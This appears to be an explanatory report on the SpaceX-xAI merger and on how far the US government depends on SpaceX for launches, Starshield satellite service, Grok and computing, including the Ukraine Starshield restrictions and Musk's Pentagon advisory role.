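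The merger left each xAI investor with a smaller percentage of a larger company. xAI made up one fifth of the combined company's $1.25 trillion value, so an investor with 5 percent of xAI, worth $12.5 billion, ended up with 1 percent of SpaceX. An investor would have needed a quarter of xAI to reach the 5 percent threshold in the merged company through xAI shares alone.

Humain's $3 billion investment came to 1.2 percent of xAI and, after the merger, about 0.24 percent of SpaceX. Its share of the votes was even smaller because Musk's shares carry ten votes each.

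Based on these sums, the merger appears to have given no known foreign investor any real power over SpaceX. But it gave xAI's foreign investors a financial interest in a company that builds spy satellites, which they did not have through xAI. This new risk is probably small unless an investor also has a side agreement that gives it confidential information. SpaceX has not said publicly whether any such agreements exist.

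SpaceX's stock market listing in June probably affected foreign ownership more than the merger did. As a private company, SpaceX could largely choose its shareholders. Now almost anyone, including Chinese investors, can buy its shares on Nasdaq. But investors must generally disclose holdings above 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares, and ordinary shareholders receive only the information SpaceX makes public.

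### The risks that SpaceX lists itself

SpaceX acknowledges many of the critics' concerns in its pre-listing filing. It says that using AI, including its own products, could lead to the disclosure of classified information, and that Grok has "been alleged to be susceptible to 'data poisoning'". About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 came from US government agencies. Some of its government contracts require security clearances, and SpaceX warns that it could lose classified work if it does not keep those clearances.

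Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are a poor guide to how likely each danger is. One warning is more informative because it describes the company's condition at the time. In June, four months after the merger, SpaceX said it was still putting in place the managers, controls and procedures that its AI business needs, and that many of these steps were "not yet complete". The Pentagon had announced its agreement with SpaceX for classified networks a month earlier. The unfinished integration is a risk that the merger did create, though it should shrink with time.

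The merger also ties SpaceX to the legal troubles of Grok and X. SpaceX tells investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode increase the risk of lawsuits and regulatory action. It also says that investigations into sexual images could cause it to lose access to some markets, as has happened before. The Jerusalem Post noted that it was unclear whether such a ban would apply to all of SpaceX or only to xAI.

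A dispute over X had already hurt SpaceX once, when the two were separate companies. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian assets because X had defied orders to suspend accounts, and the government later seized $3.3 million from Starlink and X, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*. The court treated Musk's control of both companies as sufficient grounds for the freeze. Now that SpaceX owns X, other courts have a simpler argument for freezing SpaceX's assets over X's conduct, and any fines against X reduce SpaceX's profits.

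## The case that the government depends too much on Musk's companies

Brazil's court acted against one of Musk's companies to put pressure on another. Critics of the merger worry that Musk could do the reverse and use the government's need for one product to get what he wants on another matter. SpaceX sells federal agencies rocket launches, satellite communications and an AI model, and it has tried to sell the Pentagon computing capacity. The danger depends on how easily agencies could buy each of these elsewhere.

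SpaceX also needs the government, which limits what it can threaten. It earned roughly $3.7 billion from US agencies in 2025, a fifth of its $18.7 billion in revenue. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* notes that total revenue includes X and xAI, so the government's share of SpaceX's older business is probably higher. Without the AI segment's revenue, the government's share would be about 24 percent, assuming agencies paid that segment very little.

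### Launch

In 2025, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches and all five US cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. Politico put SpaceX's share of all US launches that year at 85 percent, according to *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026). That figure is a weaker measure of the government's dependence, because SpaceX launches mostly for itself. Of the 165 flights its Falcon 9 rocket made that year, 122 carried Starlink satellites (Dinner, 2026, *Goodbye, Falcon 9*).

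The Space Force, which buys nearly all military launches, has tried to spread the work among more companies. In April 2025 it divided $13.5 billion in contracts among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance (ULA) and Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin (Albon, 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). In July 2026 it also let Impulse Space and Relativity Federal compete for launches (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*).

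But the main rivals' rockets keep failing. In February 2026 a solid rocket nozzle failed on ULA's new Vulcan, grounding it for nine months, according to Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026). In May Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on the company's only Florida launchpad. Vulcan flew again on 15 November but failed to reach orbit, according to Smith's *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (2026). Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time* called this the first mission ULA had lost. ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026) reported weak booster performance just after liftoff but no sign of trouble in the solid rockets whose nozzles the company had redesigned, so the fault may be a new one.

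SpaceX gets more work after each failure. Space Systems Command's *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline* reported that the Space Force moved a GPS satellite from Vulcan to Falcon 9, and in October SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported a larger transfer of six launches. Buying from SpaceX is also quick. In Space Systems Command's *Space Force Awards Task Orders to Launch Space Based Sensing and Targeting*, officials said they bought 18 Falcon 9 launches for $1.6 billion within two months of identifying the need.

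NASA has even less choice for its astronauts. It hired both SpaceX and Boeing to carry crews, but Boeing's Starliner capsule has yet to complete a successful crewed test, according to Ars Technica's *A "disaster waiting to happen"?* (2026). Behind the Black's *NASA practically eliminates any Starliner flights before ISS retires* reported that in May 2026 NASA said it would add up to six flights to SpaceX's contract without competition, enough to cover the space station through 2030. The remaining option is Russia's three-seat Soyuz, which used to cost NASA tens of millions of dollars a seat, according to Fortune (2025).

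### Satellite communications

Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, while Amazon's competing Leo network has nearly 400. Starshield is harder to replace than an ordinary internet service because it also offers target tracking, reconnaissance and early missile warning.

Amazon needs other companies' rockets to catch up. It has booked 38 launches on Vulcan, and it lost 40 satellites in the November failure. The New Glenn that exploded in May was also due to carry Leo satellites, although none were on board. Amazon, one of Starlink's main competitors, has even paid SpaceX for some launches on Falcon 9. The shortage of rockets therefore protects SpaceX's satellite business as well as its launch business.

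The Space Force's Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve is a program for securing commercial satellite services in wartime. In October 2026, the Space Force picked six companies for it, all of which monitor objects in space, as Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*. *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the reserve has no communications companies under contract, although the Space Force created it after a 2022 dispute between SpaceX and Ukraine.

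### Refusing or restricting service

A supplier can use a customer's dependence as leverage by refusing service, dropping a product the customer needs, or making one product a condition of another. Musk has openly threatened to refuse service. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied on X that SpaceX, whose Dragon capsule carries NASA's crews, would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately", according to AFP's *In row with Trump, Musk says will end critical US spaceship program* (2025).

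Musk soon appeared to back down, and SpaceX flew every US mission to the station that year. The episode is better evidence of Musk's temper than of a plan to coerce the government, and Trump had made the first threat. But the government had worse alternatives than Musk did. Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs* noted that losing Dragon would leave NASA with Soyuz or the troubled Starliner. NASA decided a year later to buy more Dragon flights, which suggests that it had not found a way to reduce its dependence on SpaceX.

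The Starshield case in Ukraine is more serious because users lost service. Ukrainian crews use Starshield to steer interceptor drones into Russia's jet-powered attack drones. In October 2026 their drones began losing the connection above about 160 kilometers per hour, which halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, according to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026). Ukraine reported that the service was working again on 24 October, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026), but the speed cap returned in November. President Zelensky told Bloomberg later that month that it was still in force, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*.

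Nobody has accepted responsibility. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that Musk, Kyiv and the White House gave conflicting explanations in October. Musk accused Ukraine of using the civilian Starlink service for lethal attacks and said he had closed this "loophole", but that the US government decides how Starshield is used. In November, SpaceX denied limiting the service and blamed a technical problem, an explanation Zelensky did not believe.

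YAC News reports that the Wall Street Journal found that Musk personally ordered the October limits and that Trump later phoned him to ask for their removal. This secondhand account deserves some caution. If it is right, the head of a contractor restricted a service that the Pentagon was paying for, and the president had to ask him to restore it. Musk says American officials set the limits, which would instead show government control. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons have told SpaceX to preserve its records on the matter, which could settle who gave the order.

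The case for excessive dependence is stronger for satellites than for Grok, even if one assumes the worst. SpaceX runs the Starshield network itself and can change the service immediately. If the Pentagon runs its copy of Grok on classified servers that SpaceX cannot access, SpaceX could withhold updates and support but could not switch the model off.

### Retiring Falcon 9

SpaceX also plans to retire Falcon 9, the rocket that the government relies on most. Musk wrote on 22 August that "winding down Falcon" would make sense once Starship flies reliably several times a week. Industry reports suggest that SpaceX may end all but a few Falcon 9 missions from 2028, though it would probably keep flying NASA's missions to the space station. By late August, Starship had made only 13 test flights, none of them to orbit, so the 2028 date could slip.

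Politico reported in October that many military satellites are not designed to fit on Starship. It also reported that the Space Force had recently tried to book launches for three future missions, but that SpaceX declined and no other company offered to take them. According to Boggioni, two of those missions were for the Space Development Agency, whose planned low-orbit network will have hundreds of satellites.

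The report of the refusals relies on two unnamed people familiar with the missions. Brigadier General Eric Zarybnisky, who oversees launch buying for the Space Force, told Politico that he was not worried about its ability to fly any mission, though he admitted to temporary problems while new companies start flying. SpaceX is still taking plenty of other government work, including 18 launches it is due to complete by the end of 2027.

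SpaceX has an ordinary commercial reason to prefer a larger, fully reusable rocket, so none of this looks like an attempt to extract a concession. But a supplier without serious rivals can follow its own schedule while its customers adjust. The merger may add to the problem by making federal payloads compete with SpaceX's AI business for space on Starship. Starlust's *SpaceX plans on 'winding down Falcon' once Starship becomes operational* noted that SpaceX now wants to use the rocket for its own orbital data centers as well as new Starlink satellites.

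### Tying Grok to rockets or satellites

The merger most directly affects the third kind of leverage. SpaceX could offer an agency cheaper Starshield service if the agency also bought Grok, or give Grok's customers priority when satellite capacity runs short. Musk could have arranged this between separate companies, but it is easier now that one company sells both products under the Starshield name.

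To prove the charge, critics would need a bid, contract or message in which SpaceX made the sale of one product depend on the sale of another. Grok's early sales suggest that the government bought it separately from rockets. The Pentagon's AI office gave xAI a contract with the same $200 million ceiling as its rivals, and the General Services Administration sold Grok through a general catalog, while the Space Force bought rockets through a separate program. However, these sales came before the merger, and the terms of the later classified agreements are not public.

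SpaceX could also benefit without asking for anything. An official who needs a satellite launched next year might hesitate to cancel a Grok contract for fear of annoying the only company with a rocket ready, and no contract would record that pressure.

### Grok's competitors

Grok itself faces strong competition. GenAI.mil also offers Gemini and ChatGPT, and their makers, Google and OpenAI, are among the eight companies cleared for classified networks.

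The Pentagon's experience with Grok suggests how long it would need to bring in a replacement. Lopez quoted Hegseth promising in January that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month", but it did not go live until the end of August, a little over eight months after the original agreement. Project Maven moved faster and was using Grok by mid-June, less than four months after news of xAI's classified agreement. Switching to a model already on the network should be quicker still, though staff would have to test it and rebuild their saved workflows.

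Claude is the best counterexample, since defense officials expected in February that it would be very hard to replace. But that was mainly because they had no second classified model installed, and the Pentagon has since installed one. Stanley's untested claim that Grok has unique features would be a better argument for dependence.

### Anthropic's computing contract

If the Pentagon replaced Grok with Claude, it might still depend partly on SpaceX, because Anthropic rents computing capacity in xAI's data centers. Over a full year, that agreement is worth about four times what all US agencies together paid SpaceX in 2025. SpaceX could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and Anthropic, a competitor, would lose a large amount of computing power that it would struggle to replace in that time.

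If SpaceX cut off Anthropic's computing to hurt a rival, it would lose the rent. Anthropic also uses computing from Amazon and Google, and would probably protect a government contract before its consumer business. Gemini does not face this risk because Google runs it in its own data centers. SpaceX's computing contract with Anthropic makes Claude a less independent alternative to Grok, but the Pentagon still has an alternative.

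The Pentagon's own talks with SpaceX about computing capacity matter more for dependence. Under a deal, the Pentagon could end up running other companies' models in SpaceX's data centers, so having several models would protect it much less in a dispute with SpaceX.

### Musk's control and his role at the Pentagon

SpaceX's directors and other shareholders have little power to restrain Musk if he picks a fight with a major customer, unlike their counterparts at many listed companies. Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect a majority of the board. SpaceX says Musk can choose those directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. He could therefore sell enough stock to lose his majority of the total vote and still pick most of the board. The company also planned to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules.

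Musk already controlled SpaceX before the merger, so the deal did not create this problem, but it put Grok under the same voting structure. The Defense Production Act gives the government some protection by letting the president order companies to put defense work first. The law could help if SpaceX refused a launch, but it could not fix technical problems with a rival's rocket.

Musk also advises the Pentagon on what to buy. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth appointed him to lead Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare, with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build*, reports that the study covers fields including AI, autonomy and robotics, and that its recommendations are due on 28 January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project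 Meridian*, reports that its scope runs from underground warfare to "the cislunar frontier", the space between the Earth and the Moon.

The study cannot set policy, but the Pentagon may buy what it recommends. SpaceX and Anduril could both benefit, as McQue and Bowman (2026) noted in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*. Three watchdog groups (CREW, Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight) have sued the Pentagon. They argue that the study amounts to a federal advisory committee and is working in secret, without the charter and balanced membership the law requires, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026).

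The Pentagon replies that MITRE, the nonprofit running the study, applies conflict-of-interest safeguards. The value of those safeguards depends on whether they keep Musk away from questions that affect SpaceX's sales. The study covers both AI and space, so a strict rule would exclude him from much of the work he was appointed to lead.

### How quickly the government could change supplier

The best reply to the charge of dependence is that the government keeps paying for alternatives. In August 2026 the Pentagon hired Rocket Lab, STR and an unnamed company to work on aircraft-tracking satellites, a project SpaceX already had underway. Novelly (2026) described the awards as a hedge in *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*. SpaceX's defenders can also argue that it won its position by building rockets that work. Without Falcon 9, the satellites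 that the Space Force moved off Vulcan would still need a rocket.

Both points are fair, but a contract with a rival reduces dependence only once the rival can deliver. The times in the table are rough estimates based on each product's recent history.

| Product | Likely time to replace SpaceX | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| National security launches | Several years for most missions | Vulcan is grounded, and New Glenn will probably not fly before 2027 |
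| Astronaut flights | Perhaps not before the station retires | Starliner has not completed a successful crewed test |
| Satellite communications | Several years | Amazon's network is small and short of rockets |
| AI model | Up to eight months, less if another model is already installed | Testing and rebuilding workflows |
| Computing capacity | Little to replace unless the Pentagon signs a deal | Anthropic's contract creates only indirect exposure |

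The government depends heavily on SpaceX for launch and satellite communications, a reliance that began well before the merger, but it depends little on the company for AI. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, officials ordered agencies to stop using Claude and accepted the disruption. They could drop Grok with similar or less disruption, but they could not cut off SpaceX as a whole without leaving most of the military's new satellites on the ground.
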